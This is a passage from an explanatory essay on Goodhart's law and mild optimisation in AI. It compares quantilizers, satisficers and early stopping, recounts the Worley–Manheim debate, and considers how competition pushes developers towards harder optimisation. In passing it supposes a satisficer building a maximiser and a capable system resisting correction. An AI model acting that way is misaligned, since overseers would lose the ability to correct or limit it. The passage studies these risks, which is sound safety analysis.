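Satisficing means accepting any action that reaches a set score. In the table's example, a satisficer that required a score of 2.33 would accept the same top 1% of actions as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01, but it might choose a disastrous one every time. The quantilizer's guarantee comes from choosing among those actions at random, in proportion to their probability under the trusted distribution, which a satisficer doesn't do. A satisficer also has a stronger reason than a quantilizer to build a maximiser, since that is a very effective way to reach a required score.

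Early stopping limits a system's training rather than the choices it makes once trained. Marklund and colleagues group it with keeping a system close to a base model, because both can limit how much the system learns about its environment. Both also reduce the good the system can do. Early stopping has a provable guarantee in some simple settings, as with Karwowski and colleagues' rule, but developers first have to know roughly how wrong the proxy could be.

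### Can anyone find the breaking point in advance?

Maier and colleagues argue that developers of general-purpose AI can't know what effect further optimisation will have. Their argument relies on mathematical results in which this effect depends largely on whether extreme errors in the proxy are more common than extreme values of the true goal. Developers would need to know how often extreme errors occur, but they use a proxy because they can't write the true goal as a formula.

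Maier and colleagues think errors can grow in any of the many directions the proxy does not constrain, so they call active harm under continued optimisation a "plausible default". They also expect a capable system to resist correction, which would make the failure irreversible. They therefore want to limit optimisation and leave a safety margin.

Nobody can calculate from the proxy alone when further optimisation will start to make results worse, but people can often judge a result even if they can't define what makes it good. Gao and colleagues found the point at which quality peaked in their experiment by measuring it, although they used another model in place of human judges. Measurement works much less well for rare errors. If people check 3,000 outputs and find no serious error, they can be fairly confident that such errors occur less than once in 1,000 outputs, but they have learned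 almost nothing about one-in-a-million errors. Developers can therefore often find the point at which ordinary quality starts to fall, but might miss the point at which rare, enormous errors become the main problem.

The claim that harm is the default is weaker. Not knowing how extreme errors behave doesn't make the worst case likely, and Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the results they use cover only particular families of distributions. Majka and El-Mhamdi also found that heavier tails don't always mean faster damage.

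The remedy is also limited by the problem it is meant to solve, because if nobody can locate the point where the proxy fails, nobody can tell whether a given safety margin is wide enough. A quantilizer partly avoids this, since the choice of *q* depends on how harmful ordinary actions are, not on where the proxy fails. People have more experience of ordinary actions, though not of their rarest consequences.

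### Is less pressure enough?

Gordon Worley doubts that reducing optimisation pressure will work. In *Goodhart’s Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, he argues that anyone who chooses by a measure will tend to pick options that the measure overrates, even if they settle for an option that is good enough. He also thinks that too little optimisation would be useless, since "it's not clear how we do better than picking at random".

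David Manheim, who with Garrabrant distinguished the four mechanisms of Goodhart's law, replied that Worley was too dismissive and worried too much about over-optimisation, though he found it strange to be arguing this. He pointed to Taylor's work as a way to optimise with much less exposure to the problem, and suggested that an AI could also act only when doing so improves several different measures without worsening any.

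Worley answered that mild optimisation only weakens the bias. He thought it would not help unless some method kept the error below a finite limit however strong the optimisation became. Manheim questioned whether optimisation would become that strong. He suggested that the first superhuman AI might level off far short of unlimited power, in which case people would need to reduce the problem substantially but not eliminate it. Worley expected AI to improve too quickly for people to step in, and deferred to Yudkowsky and Bostrom for the reasons.

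Manheim is more convincing on the narrower question. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 does much better than chance if its proxy is informative, and *k*/*q* is the kind of finite limit Worley asked for. That limit stays the same as the AI becomes more capable, provided that the trusted distribution is sound, the limit covers whole plans, and nobody lowers *q*. Another reader remarked that Worley's curse also applies to buying apples, so its presence alone is weak evidence of catastrophe. But Worley's doubts are stronger if developers can't be relied on to keep *q* unchanged.

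### Competition rewards a smaller *q*

A developer that optimises harder gets better results until something goes wrong. Suppose that 1 in a million ordinary actions is disastrous, and two firms each make one major decision a month. The cautious firm uses *q* = 0.01 and the bolder one uses *q* = 0.001. With scores like those in the table, the bolder firm does 0.7 standard deviations better per decision on average. Its chance of a disaster within five years is at most about 6%, compared with 0.6% for the cautious firm. Customers and investors would most likely see five years of better results and no sign of the extra risk. If ten firms used *q* = 0.001, the chance of at least one disaster in that time could be as high as 45%.

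The cap also applies to successes. Marklund and colleagues point out that part of the appeal of advanced AI is that it could do things nobody knows how to do, such as curing cancer. If one human plan in a billion would lead to a cure, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has at most a one in ten million chance of choosing such a plan. A developer that wants the cure therefore has a strong reason to remove the limit.

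Competition doesn't always favour harder optimisation. A firm whose chatbot gets visibly worse has its own reason to stop optimising so hard, and Grace suggests that buyers may prefer milder systems. These incentives work when the damage appears quickly and falls on the firm or its customers, but are much weaker when it is rare, delayed or borne by everyone else, as a catastrophe would be. In those cases, a limit would have to bind all the competitors, and somebody would have to check that they kept to it. Inspectors could measure the computing time a firm spends on training, but they would find it much harder to tell how selectively a finished agent chooses among its plans.
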